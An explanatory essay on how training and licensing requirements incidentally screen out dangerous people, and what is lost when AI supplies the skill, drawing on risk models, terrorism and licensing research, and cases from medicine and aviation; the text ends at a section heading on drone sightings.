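# Skill requirements as safety filters, and what can replace them when AI supplies the skill

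## What a skill requirement does besides ensuring competence

Many dangerous activities require training, including flying an aircraft, prescribing drugs, growing a virus and breaking into a company's network. Some also require a licence. A skill requirement is usually meant to ensure competence, because a pilot who cannot land will kill the passengers. But it also limits who can do the activity at all, and it has long kept out many people who would have caused harm, through malice or because they were drunk, ill or too young. AI systems now supply part of the skill, and sometimes all of it, to people who never had the training.

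A doctor learns in the ordinary course of study which drugs kill and at what dose. That study takes years, observed by teachers and alongside colleagues who take a patient's death very seriously, and a doctor who misused the knowledge would risk a career as well as prison. A stranger with a grudge can ask a chatbot and, if it answers, learn the same thing in a minute, without the training, the colleagues or a medical career to lose.

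A *skill barrier* is the training, licence or difficulty that a person must get past before being able to do something. *Incidental screening* happens when a skill barrier that exists for another reason, or for no reason, keeps out malicious, impaired or immature people. Medical schools examine their students mainly to protect patients from bad medicine, not to stop poisoners, and nobody decided that enriching uranium should be difficult. This screening is crude. It occasionally lets through a poisoner who is willing to complete the training, and it turns away far more harmless people than dangerous ones, including anyone short of money or time. That is why lowering a skill barrier usually does a good deal of good.

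### Seven functions of a skill barrier

Long training screens out some people before they learn anything, because it puts off those who are impulsive or whose anger will have passed by the second year. A man who wants revenge on his employer this week does not enrol for a doctorate in microbiology. This is *selection by effort*. Those who do enrol spend years among practitioners and absorb their views of what is unacceptable, which is the *instilling of norms*. A medical student, for example, learns the fatal dose of morphine from people who use the drug to relieve pain. Training also allows *observation by others*. A flight instructor who sits beside a student for dozens of hours has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong.

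Qualifying also gives a person something to lose. A pharmacist who sells opioids illegally risks losing a licence and a professional income, which a street dealer doesn't have.

Other functions take effect only when somebody acts. A hard task requires *fitness in the moment*, because drink, exhaustion and rage destroy the concentration it needs. A drunk who tries to write a computer virus will mostly produce errors. A job that takes more skills than one person has creates a *need for helpers*, each of whom may refuse, tell someone or make a mistake. An embezzler who cannot falsify the accounts alone, for example, has to persuade the bookkeeper to help. A skill requirement also leads to *failure of attempts*, because most people who try something far beyond their skill do not manage it. An amateur safe-breaker may wake the neighbours and leave with nothing.

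Several of these functions can protect against the same act. John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is exaggerated, lists the hurdles in a chapter for the Cato Institute. A group that wanted a bomb would have to obtain uranium through a string of paid confederates, any of whom could turn on it. It would have to gather scientists and machinists without friends, family or police wondering where they had gone. It would have to work in secret for months, perhaps more than a year, then smuggle a device that might weigh a ton and might not work. Not all of these hurdles are matters of skill. Expert advice could not make up for a shortage of uranium, and by Mueller's account, known thefts of highly enriched uranium total less than 16 pounds, while a crude bomb needs more than 100.

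### How the idea developed

The fear that knowledge might one day be the only barrier left is older than language models. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described it in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (*Wired*, 2000). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely held information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale programmes. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, that their products might copy themselves, and that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Joy foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", and remarked that the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years, and his choice of subject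 at university had in effect been a safety measure because it limited the harm he knew how to do.

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), by the legal scholar Harry Surden, offers an explanation for why a society would let such a protection go without replacing it. Surden describes latent structural constraints, which are obstacles that come from the physical or technological state of the world and make some conduct too difficult to carry on widely. A fence is an explicit constraint because somebody built it to keep people out, whereas nobody sets up a latent constraint on purpose. Court files, for example, contained social security numbers and financial details that anyone was free to read. Hardly anyone did, because a searcher had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and go through thousands of pages by hand. When courts put searchable documents on public websites,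 that protection disappeared without any legislature voting to remove it.

Surden contrasts this kind of protection with law, which threatens a penalty after the fact and so deters only people who think the likely penalty outweighs the gain. A structural constraint stops nearly everybody in advance and needs no enforcement. Because it works so well, no other safeguard is in place, and protection ends abruptly when the constraint disappears. Lawmakers are slow to notice the loss because they never had to consider the matter while the constraint held. An observer who finds no statute may also wrongly conclude that society chose to leave the interest unprotected.

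Skill barriers fit Surden's definition well, except that training changes the person who goes through it, while searching a records office does not change the searcher. Losing a skill barrier can therefore take more away. Surden also found that structural constraints block harmless conduct along with harmful conduct, and that whoever designs a replacement can aim it more narrowly at the harm.

When a task becomes easy, the possible harm depends on what its difficulty was preventing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case, "easy nukes", in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and Bostrom imagines that a bomb had then turned out to need only glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, which would spread the secret. A ban on physics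 would leave excluded physicists guessing at the reason, and some would guess correctly. Confiscating all glass and metal would come close to abolishing civilisation. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce.

For almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation, even if they would suffer greatly themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". The risk depends on how many of them have the means, and difficulty keeps that number small. The difficulty needed depends on the weapon. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but that if the same team could in a year produce a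 pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. He leaves open whether any such technology exists. His general remedy, worldwide real-time surveillance, is drastic, but he also lists partial ones that resemble rebuilt skill barriers: licences for amateur biologists, background checks in some laboratories, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers.

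Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of having the motive. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose, and people like that seldom want to kill large numbers of strangers. Amodei names some exceptions: Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people in 1995. But none of them managed to use a contagious agent. An Aum member trained in virology at Kyoto University tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, and failed. Amodei fears that AI will give a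 "disturbed loner" the ability of a virologist without whatever makes virologists unlikely to misuse it.

One objection is that many known terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that this is to be expected if attacks are hard, because only able people will succeed at them, whatever the relation between ability and motive in the general population. Crimes that take little ability, such as school shootings, attract a different sort of person. The reply is logically sound, but it also means that a list of successful attackers cannot show that ability and motive are negatively correlated, since those attackers would be skilled either way.

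Another objection, which Amodei takes more seriously, is that people with the motive to attack might not use the help. A biological attack may infect the attacker, it does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and it takes months of patience that most disturbed people lack, even with an AI system to guide them. Amodei accepts these points but still calls them "very flimsy protection". The hijackers of 11 September 2001 were patient, and a motive for mass killing need arise only once. Amodei has a stake in the matter, because he heads a company that sells these systems and campaigns for particular rules about them, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. He also applies it to governments. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane those people will be, but an autocrat with capable enough machines could do without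 them.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier claims that skilled people are less dangerous because the long process of learning also instils a moral code. He makes the argument in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, which *The Guardian* published before he posted it on his site in July 2026. Doctors know how to poison people, virus researchers may know how to make a bioweapon, and bridge engineers know where to put the explosives, but they rarely do these things. Schneier writes that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. There may have been some bravado in this, but an attack on that scale did take skill. "Script kiddies", who ran attack tools that others had written, needed very little. AI widens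 the gap much further, and people with ability but no skill tend to be outsiders who aren't bound by professional norms.

The rarity of murderous doctors supports some link between training and restraint, but it doesn't show that norms are the cause. Selection by effort, observation by teachers, or fear of losing a licence would also make such doctors rare. The right remedy depends on the explanation. A waiting period might imitate selection by effort, and a deposit or revocable licence gives people something to lose, but none of these teaches ethics. Whether trained people do less harm is an empirical question, and there is better evidence on it than anecdotes about doctors.

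### Advice, assistance and delegation

Schneier describes AI both as a "universal adviser" and as something that can break into networks with minimal prompting. These kinds of help lower the skill barrier by different amounts. With *advice*, the system tells the user how to do the task. With *assistance*, it does parts of the work. With *delegation*, it does the whole task from a stated goal. Suppose someone wants to get into a firm's computers. With advice, the system explains how a certain type of flaw works, and the user still has to find one and exploit it. With assistance, the system might write the exploit or the deceptive email, while the user plans the attack and combines the pieces. With delegation, the user names the firm, and the system breaks in and retrieves the files.

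The kind of advice that most worries Amodei is interactive, like technical support, with an AI system helping an average person over weeks or months to find out what went wrong and try again. Such advice can supply some of what a textbook leaves out, but the user still has to do the work, which takes patience, steady hands and a clear head.

AI assistance takes over some of the steps in an attack and may make an accomplice unnecessary. It does not have to be better than an expert to help an attacker. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier et al., 2025) points out that an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

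Delegating the task to an AI removes the most filtering. A person who is drunk, fifteen years old or furious can state a goal as well as anybody, and the objection about patience is much weaker when the person only has to wait. The remaining barriers are the need for a motive, access to the system, and the system's refusals. Schneier expects refusals to fail in the long run because anyone can download open-weight models and run them without refusals.

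### A model of the steps

Simple arithmetic shows how these pieces fit together. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration:

expected harmful acts = people × share with the motive × chance of completing every step

Suppose 100 people in a population of a million would like to commit some act. The act has five steps, and an untrained person who has completed the earlier steps has a 0.3 chance of completing the next. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, so the expected number of acts from the 100 people is about 0.24. If AI raises the chance of success to 0.9 for three of the steps, the chance of completing all five becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.066. The expected number of acts rises 27-fold, to between six and seven.

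The two untouched steps now limit the overall chance of success. Perfect help with the other three would only bring it to 0.09, while raising one more step from 0.3 to 0.9 would triple the current chance to about 0.2. But if one of the untouched steps is a purchase, and sellers start to verify their customers so that its chance falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the total drops tenfold and most of the rise disappears. A step that every user must pass, and where someone can carry out checks, is a *chokepoint*. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that costly stages such as finding an unknown software flaw have confined complex attacks to well-resourced groups, and that evaluators should therefore test AI on these bottlenecks. A system that raises an easy step from 0.9 to 1 increases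 the total by only a ninth.

The result depends heavily on the condition "after completing those before it." If one talent determined success at all five steps, the three people in ten who passed the first would also pass the rest, and the overall chance would be 0.3, more than a hundred times higher. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. Ten independent tries at 0.0024 give about a 2 percent chance of at least one success, and ten at 0.066 give nearly 50 percent. The same help is therefore much more useful to an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again than to one whose first failure brings the police.

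Professional risk models have the same structure with more parts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of computer attacks. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through every step and the damage from a success. They estimated a baseline without AI, then how each factor would change once AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage, and no single factor accounted for the rise. They found no consistent pattern of AI helping weaker attackers more than strong ones, which fits poorly with the idea that falling skill barriers mostly empower the unskilled.

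These estimates are very uncertain. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the others. Where both made estimates, the humans' increase in risk could be more than ten times the models'. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Multiplication also magnifies small disagreements. If the five steps in the invented example had been 0.2 each, the starting chance would have been about an eighth as large. Careful people have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. Arms Control Wonk (2007) reported that Matthew Bunn multiplied the number of plausible groups by the yearly chance that each would try and by several other factors, and got a risk of just over 3 percent a year. Mueller looked at a similar chain of hurdles and judged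 success extremely unlikely.

Amodei's negative correlation between skill and motive reduces the expected number of trained people who have the motive. Suppose 10,000 of the million people are trained, each with a 0.9 chance of success at every step and so a 0.59 chance overall, and the total number of people with the motive is still 100. If motive is equally common among trained and untrained people, on average one of the 100 is trained. If it is about a tenth as common among trained people, the expected number is 0.1.

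| Expected harmful acts | Before AI | AI raises three steps to 0.9 for the untrained | AI raises all five steps to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive equally common in both groups | 0.83 | 7.1 | 59 |
| Motive a tenth as common among the trained | 0.30 | 6.6 | 59 |

Before AI, the restraint of trained people cuts the expected harm by almost two thirds. Once three steps are easy, it cuts the harm by about 7 percent, and once everybody has a trained person's ability, restraint makes no difference. The correlation therefore lowers the expected harm before AI and makes the increase larger. Harm rises 22-fold in the lower row, compared with less than ninefold in the upper row.

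The lower row also supports Amodei's reply about educated terrorists. Trained people are 1 percent of this population and have the motive far less often than others, yet before AI they commit about a fifth of the successful acts. After AI raises the three steps, their share falls below 1 percent. A similar fall among real offenders would suggest that a skill barrier had been screening people out, and police and court records could show it even where nobody knows how many people had the motive.

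## Do trained people do less harm?

Schneier is right that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare, but murderers and terrorists are rare in every occupation. Testing whether long training restrains people requires checking whether trained people are less likely to turn violent than untrained people of similar background. The best-known research on the question instead works backward from people who have already joined violent groups to what they had studied.

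### Engineers in violent groups

The social scientists Gambetta and Hertog found in *Engineers of jihad* (2016) that engineers make up a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals. They collected the names of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, from 30 nationalities, and searched for their biographies. Of the 284 whose education they could establish, 196 (69 percent) had at least begun higher education, compared with an enrolment rate of about 12 percent in the Arab world in the 1980s. Of the 178 whose subject of study they could find, 78 had studied engineering.

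Engineers were only about 3.5 percent of working men in the same countries. Even if none of the militants with missing records were engineers, engineers would still make up 19 percent of the list. Many of the militants had been to university, so comparing them with other students is fairer. About 18 percent of male students studied engineering, compared with 44 percent of the militants whose subject is known.

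Other movements look different:

| Group | People with a known subject | Engineers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Islamists in the Muslim world | 178 | 78 (44%) |
| Violent Islamists living in the West | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Far-right extremists in Germany and Austria | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 93 | 10 (11%) |

Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers on the violent left. Members of Germany's Red Army Faction and Italy's Red Brigades were often highly educated, but mostly in law or the humanities. The far right had few graduates of any kind. A technical education does not seem to push people towards violence in general, or to hold them back from it.

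None of this makes engineers dangerous as a group. Consider a hypothetical country with 10 million working men, 350,000 of them engineers, where 1,000 of the men are violent extremists, 190 of them engineers. About one engineer in 1,800 is then an extremist, compared with one in 12,000 of the other men. Engineers are more than six times as likely to be extremists, but a police force that suspected every engineer would be wrong about more than 99.9 percent of them. Schneier's remark about rarity concerns the share of engineers who are violent, so it is consistent with the finding that engineers are overrepresented among violent people.

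The finding still counts against the idea that skilled people seldom have the motive. Amodei replies that hard attacks need able people, but this explains only part of the finding. The list is of group members, many of whom never carried out an attack, and Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that the groups recruited for technical skill. A few specialists usually build the bombs, and many engineers in Hamas held non-technical management posts. But recruiters did look for educated people. In a document from the late 1980s, al-Qaeda said that members should ideally have a college degree. A group that prefers graduates will contain many of them even if graduates are no keener to join than other people.

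This preference does not explain why engineers outnumber other graduates. In an interview on the Stanford CIS website, they argued that the pattern appears in too many unconnected groups to have started with one engineer recruiting his friends. They think two causes combined: engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers and who are both religious and conservative, and ambitious engineers in much of the Middle East found that the careers their governments had promised them did not exist.

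The evidence for the first cause comes from surveys. In 1984, 46 percent of male engineering academics in the United States described themselves as both religious and conservative, the highest share in any discipline. American students showed the same ranking of subjects, even in their first four semesters, so engineers seem to bring these views to university. In a 1948 survey of 3,890 Cairo University students, those studying engineering expressed the most sympathy for fascism. But holding such opinions is very different from committing violence, and most of the data come from the United States, which produced few of the militants.

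Saudi Arabia provides some evidence for the second cause. Its economy could employ nearly all its engineers, and only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants with a known subject had studied engineering, compared with about nine expected at the rate on the main list. Graduates generally had better prospects in the West, and far fewer of the Islamist militants there were graduates. Only 33 of 265 had a known university background, although information was missing for most of them.

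Medicine would be a better test of whether professional norms restrain people, because medical students learn early that they must not harm their patients. Of the people on the main list whose subject is known, 23 (13 percent) had studied medicine, pharmacology or science. About 10 percent of male students in Egypt and Jordan studied these subjects. So graduates in medicine and science, taken together, were at least as common in violent groups as one would expect from their share of students, though the result might be different for doctors alone.

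### Education and the success of attacks

Records of failed attacks do support Amodei's reply. Benmelech and Berrebi (2007), in *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, used Israeli Security Agency reports on 148 Palestinian suicide bombers between 2000 and 2005. Of these, 42 failed because their explosives did not go off, someone stopped them, they panicked, or they backed out. Only 7 percent of those who failed had gone beyond secondary school, compared with 23 percent of the rest. This means that about 3 of the 27 bombers who had gone beyond secondary school failed, compared with 39 of the 121 others. Each extra year of age also lowered the chance of failing by four or five percentage points.

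Among bombers who reached a target in a large city, those with higher education killed about six more people on average than those without. They were less effective than others against less important targets, and education made no clear difference to the number of people injured. Because the organisations assigned bombers to targets, it is hard to separate the effect of a bomber's ability from the effect of the target. Education here probably stands for general ability and composure, since a degree in a subject like law doesn't teach anything about explosives.

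Including failed attacks also makes the bombers look less educated. An earlier study by Berrebi found that 55 percent had some higher education, but it left out bombers who failed or killed nobody. Benmelech and Berrebi included them and found 18 percent. The two studies cover different years, but Benmelech and Berrebi think that counting only successful attackers probably inflated the earlier figure. The comparison with the general population is also rough, because their estimate that 8 percent of Palestinians had higher education comes from a 1993 survey of men aged 16 to 50, and university attendance may have risen in the following decade.

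The economist Gary Becker had predicted that attackers who failed would be less educated than those who succeeded, because recruits with good economic prospects would volunteer only for missions that were likely to succeed. If he was right, having a promising career to lose deters some trained people from attacking at all and leads others to hold out for a more destructive attack.

General education is also no substitute for practice in the task itself. Michael Kenney, a political scientist who studied Islamist militants in Britain and Spain, found that many could read bomb-making manuals and security advice but lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. They made elementary mistakes that often led the police to them. In June 2007 Bilal Abdulla, a hospital doctor, and Kafeel Ahmed, an engineer, left two car bombs in central London, but neither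 exploded. The next day they drove a jeep loaded with gas canisters into the terminal at Glasgow Airport, and only Ahmed died. Their professional training had not stopped them from trying to kill people, but their inexperience at making bombs saved a great many lives.

### Character tests and licences

Some professions try to screen out bad people on purpose. Every US jurisdiction requires applicants to the bar to show good moral character, and asks them about debts, arrests, past jobs and, often, mental health. In *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2013) looked at lawyers who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992, and compared the answers of those who were later disciplined with the answers of those who were not. Several disclosures were associated with a higher risk of discipline, including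 overdue credit accounts, traffic violations and treatment for a psychological disorder.

The answers were nevertheless almost useless for deciding whom to admit. Only about 2.5 percent of the 6,159 lawyers were later disciplined, so a warning sign that doubled the risk would raise it to just 5 percent. Suppose one applicant in ten had such a sign. Rejecting all of them, about 616 people, would keep out 31 who would later have been disciplined and 585 who would not, and would still admit more than 120 who would be.

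In *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), a study of 1,343 applicants' forms, the same researchers suggest that some of the links may have more to do with careers than character. A lawyer with poor grades and large debts may end up in the kind of practice that attracts more complaints.

The Connecticut data cover only people who applied and were admitted, which is an important gap because someone with a fraud conviction may never have applied. Levin (2023), in *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)*, lists deterring applicants among the inquiry's problems, and nothing in the data shows that the people who stay away are the dangerous ones. Violence would be even harder to predict because it is much rarer among lawyers than the misconduct that bar authorities punish. Even a very strong warning sign would mostly flag harmless people.

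Research on occupational licensing in general is not much more encouraging. A 2015 White House review concluded that most studies had found no improvement in quality or safety from licensing, though it noted that quality is hard to measure. Economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth. There are exceptions. Maternal deaths, for example, fell by several percent when American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century.

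These studies measure competence, and they often compare strict licensing with looser licensing. They provide very little evidence about whether a licence keeps out people who mean harm. A licensing rule could deter a would-be poisoner even if it didn't improve patients' dental health, but we can't assume that it does.

### Skilled people who killed

Individual cases show how the protections fail, though not how common such people are. Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and sickened 17 others. The FBI traced the spores to a flask that Ivins kept, and prosecutors were preparing charges when he killed himself in 2008. No court tested the evidence, and a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish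 where the spores had come from.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, he was not restrained by two decades among scientists who worked to protect people from anthrax, or by his colleagues' observation. A panel led by a psychiatrist later reviewed his medical records and found a history of mental illness from before the army hired him, serious enough to have barred him from a security clearance if the army had known. Prosecutors also believed that he wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for years, which would make his stake in his profession part of the motive.

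Healthcare workers who murder patients need much less skill than Ivins did. Professional qualifications keep many people out of these jobs, but those who qualify gain access to patients and are trusted, so they arouse less suspicion. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, signed many of his victims' death certificates himself. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000, and a public inquiry later identified 215 victims. A Rotterdam court sentenced a 23-year-old nurse to 20 years in prison for killing five patients with insulin, according to NL Times' *Rotterdam nurse gets 20 years, treatment for five insulin killings* (2019).

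In another Rotterdam case, the profession did recognise the danger before a student qualified. Fouad L., a medical student at Erasmus MC, the city's university hospital, had earned all his credits, although the hospital had suspended him for two years during his clinical training. According to Dutch News' *Public prosecutor warned Erasmus about shooter’s behaviour* (2023), public prosecutors then wrote to the hospital about his conviction for animal abuse and signs of psychotic behaviour. The examination board withheld his diploma until he had undergone a psychological assessment.

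On 28 September 2023 L. shot dead a neighbour and her 14-year-old daughter, then went to the hospital and killed Jurgen Damen, a lecturer and family doctor, in a room full of students. According to the court's account in Erasmus Magazine's *Fouad L. sentenced to life* (2025), he began planning in earnest in March 2023, when he learned of the assessment and took it to mean that he would never get his diploma. (Press reports differ slightly on the dates, and Times Higher Education put the prosecutors' warning in May.) He bought weapons, practised aiming them, and renewed his university enrolment so that he could still enter the buildings. The court sentenced him to life in prison. Both sides appealed, and according to Dagblad010's *Eis in hoger beroep 30 jaar cel en tbs tegen de 'Erasmusschutter'* (2026), prosecutors have again asked for 30 years and compulsory psychiatric treatment, with a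 ruling due on 16 December 2026.

L. had persisted through years of medical training despite long delays, so the effort required did not screen him out, and any norms he had learned did not stop him. Observation by others worked in part, since it kept him from practising medicine. But he used guns and petrol bombs, which require no medical training, so withholding the diploma could protect only future patients. It also left him with less to lose, because fear of losing a career restrains people only while they expect to have one, and a screening decision can end that expectation in a day. The board could hardly have ignored the warning for that reason, but rejecting a candidate creates its own risk if nobody monitors them afterwards.

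An official inquiry found that several authorities had worried that L. would become a doctor but had no legal grounds to detain him or force him into care. It concluded that care and safety professionals could not have prevented the killings (summarised in NL Times, *Suspect in Rotterdam & Erasmus Medical Center fatal shootings was "very calculating"*, 2024).

Dutch medical schools also find it hard to remove students whom their own staff consider unfit, which limits how much teachers' observation helps. Erasmus Magazine's *Why it is so difficult to expel unsuitable medical students* describes a woman whose first hospital placement ended after a month because she had endangered patients. Erasmus MC had a strong enough file to expel her only in 2022, after a suspension, psychiatric treatment, several resits and two psychological evaluations. Erasmus Magazine's *Expelling unsuitable medical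 students is very difficult* reports that the hospital has since changed how it assesses placements, partly so that supervisors can criticise a student without having to fail them at once.

### Selection, training or something to lose

If trained people are less dangerous, Schneier's explanation, that training changes them, has the least evidence. Engineering students already held views typical of engineers near the start of their courses, and Ivins and L. killed despite having spent years among people with strong norms against killing. But the student surveys asked about politics and religion, not professional ethics, and two killers cannot show that medical or scientific training failed to restrain thousands of others.

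Selection has slightly better support. People with different outlooks choose different subjects, before the teaching can have had much effect. But engineering seems to have attracted more people who were open to one kind of extremism, and the Connecticut study suggests that deliberately selecting for good character adds little.

The idea that trained people have more to lose fits the evidence best. Engineers were not unusually common among militants in Saudi Arabia, where they had good careers, and L. began to plan his attack when he thought his career was over. This support is also weak, because the Saudi figure is based on 20 people and fits another explanation equally well, that unemployed engineers are angry regardless of what they have to lose. A deposit or a revocable licence would not reduce that anger.

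Dutch medical school admissions may offer a much better test. For decades, the schools admitted many students by lottery, and economists have used the results to measure how much a medical education adds to income. Matching the lottery records with criminal records could show whether applicants who won a place went on to commit fewer violent crimes than those who lost. Since chance decided who got in, the two groups should have been alike at the start, which would rule out selection as the explanation for any difference. It would still be hard to tell whether the training or the career was responsible. Serious violence is also so rare among would-be doctors that even a large effect might not show up.

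## Flying: flight schools, model aircraft and consumer drones

Automation lowered the skill needed for flying long before chatbots existed, so some of the consequences are already visible. Flying an airliner still requires long training and a licence, but almost anyone can fly a small drone without either, within minutes of opening the box.

### What flight instructors noticed

In August 2001 Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, enrolled in a simulator course for the Boeing 747-400 at a Pan Am flight academy near Minneapolis. Most students there were newly hired airline pilots or working pilots on a refresher course, but Moussaoui had about 50 hours in light aircraft and no private pilot's licence. He had paid more than $8,000 in cash, and said he only wanted to learn to take off and land, as "an ego boosting thing". On 15 August, after he had taken two days of classes and one simulator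 session, a manager called the FBI, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006).

The FBI opened an investigation within half an hour. Moussaoui's instructor told agents the next day that he had never had a student like Moussaoui, who already knew how to use the panel that controls the autopilot and was very interested in how the cabin doors worked. The agent on the case, a private pilot, was worried by the automation. Two people could fly a 747-400, and easy-to-read screens had replaced many of its dials, so he feared that a complete novice might not need much training to do something terrible with one. That afternoon the agent had immigration officers arrest Moussaoui for overstaying his visa-free visit, to keep him from attending the evening's simulator session.

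The instructors did nearly all they could. One of them warned the FBI that a fully fuelled 747 could be used as a bomb, according to a congressman whom Dawn quoted that December. But FBI headquarters thought there was too little evidence for a warrant to search Moussaoui's laptop, and agents obtained one only on 11 September, after the attacks.

The four hijackers who flew the planes that day had also trained at American schools, and nobody stopped them. Pan Am had reported one of them, Hani Hanjour, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the complaint was about his poor English, according to Gordon's *Eagan flight trainer wouldn't let unease about Moussaoui rest*. Moussaoui himself had spent about three months at a beginners' school in Oklahoma, and the FBI had nothing on him in its files when the call came from Minnesota. He could barely fly, which was unremarkable among beginners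 but stood out in Minnesota, where everyone else on such courses was a professional.

After the attacks, Congress barred flight schools from training foreigners until the government had checked that the students posed no threat. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs these checks, and its *Flight Training Security Program* (2024) finalised a rule that had been provisional for 20 years. *Flight Training Security Program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that schools and independent instructors must check every student's citizenship, train their employees in security awareness every two years and name a security coordinator. The employee training is meant to make alertness of the kind shown in Minnesota routine. It matters most for American students, whom the TSA does not vet under this programme. The effect of these rules on terrorism is almost impossible to measure,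 because attacks by people fresh from flight school were extremely rare before 2001 too.

### A licensed pilot who hid his illness

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked him out and crashed the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the autopilot flew the whole descent, so the act took almost no concentration. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found that he had selected similar settings several times while alone in the cockpit on the outbound flight that morning.

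He had passed every check the profession had. Depression had delayed the renewal of his medical certificate in 2009, and the doctors who renewed it in later years knew this. But its conditions did not require regular assessments by a psychiatrist. His last examination was in July 2014, and he fell ill again in December. From then on, safety depended on his reporting himself unfit. The BEA doubts that self-reporting can work with a psychotic illness, which damages the judgement a pilot needs to report it.

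He also had strong reasons to keep quiet. If he lost his licence, his insurance would have made a single payment of about €60,000, roughly what his training had cost, and would not have covered his lost income. Having something to lose normally discourages a professional from doing harm, but in this case it probably encouraged a dangerously ill man to hide his illness and keep flying.

Other people had a chance to notice. A doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash, and his doctors gave him sick notes, probably assuming he would stay at home. None of them alerted the authorities. Under German law, doctors who broke confidentiality faced up to a year in prison, and the exception for imminent danger was vague. Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report such a danger. He flew on 35 days in his last three months, between six periods of sick leave, and no colleague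 reported a concern. Airline pilots may fly with the same colleague only a few times, which makes gradual changes hard to spot.

The captain could not break down the cockpit door because regulators had required reinforced doors after the 2001 attacks. The BEA decided against recommending a different door because it considered hijackers the greater threat. European regulators advised airlines to always keep two people in the cockpit, which the BEA thought would make such a suicide harder but not impossible. The BEA was more hopeful about reducing what pilots lose by admitting illness. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already let some pilots fly on approved antidepressants under close medical supervision, and the BEA cites studies that found this improves safety.

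### From model clubs to self-stabilising drones

For decades, flying a model aircraft by radio took practice. Pilots had to correct the aircraft's balance constantly, and left and right seemed to swap whenever it flew towards them. Beginners crashed a lot, usually close to where they stood. Many joined a club, where an experienced member could take over through a second transmitter and they learned how high to fly and what to avoid. American regulators mostly left the hobby alone. The FAA's 1981 guidance was a short set of voluntary standards, such as staying below 400 feet and telling the airport before flying within three miles of it.

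A consumer drone with four rotors balances itself. Sensors measure its tilt and movement many times a second, and software adjusts the speed of each motor. Satellite positioning keeps it hovering in place when the operator lets go of the controls, and many models fly back to the launch point if they lose the radio signal. The Chinese company DJI brought this to a mass market with its Phantom in 2013. The operator still decides where to go, so this is assistance rather than delegation, but the machine does the part that used to take months to learn. Hovering is notoriously difficult with a traditional model helicopter. In recent American tracking data, drones were standing still almost half the time.

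New drone owners no longer needed a club, so many never met the people who would have taught them the rules or noticed that they were reckless. Distance also made their mistakes more dangerous. A beginner's model aeroplane usually came down in the field it took off from, but a beginner who makes a bad decision with a drone can fly it a mile or more into the path of an aircraft.

### Sightings and collisions

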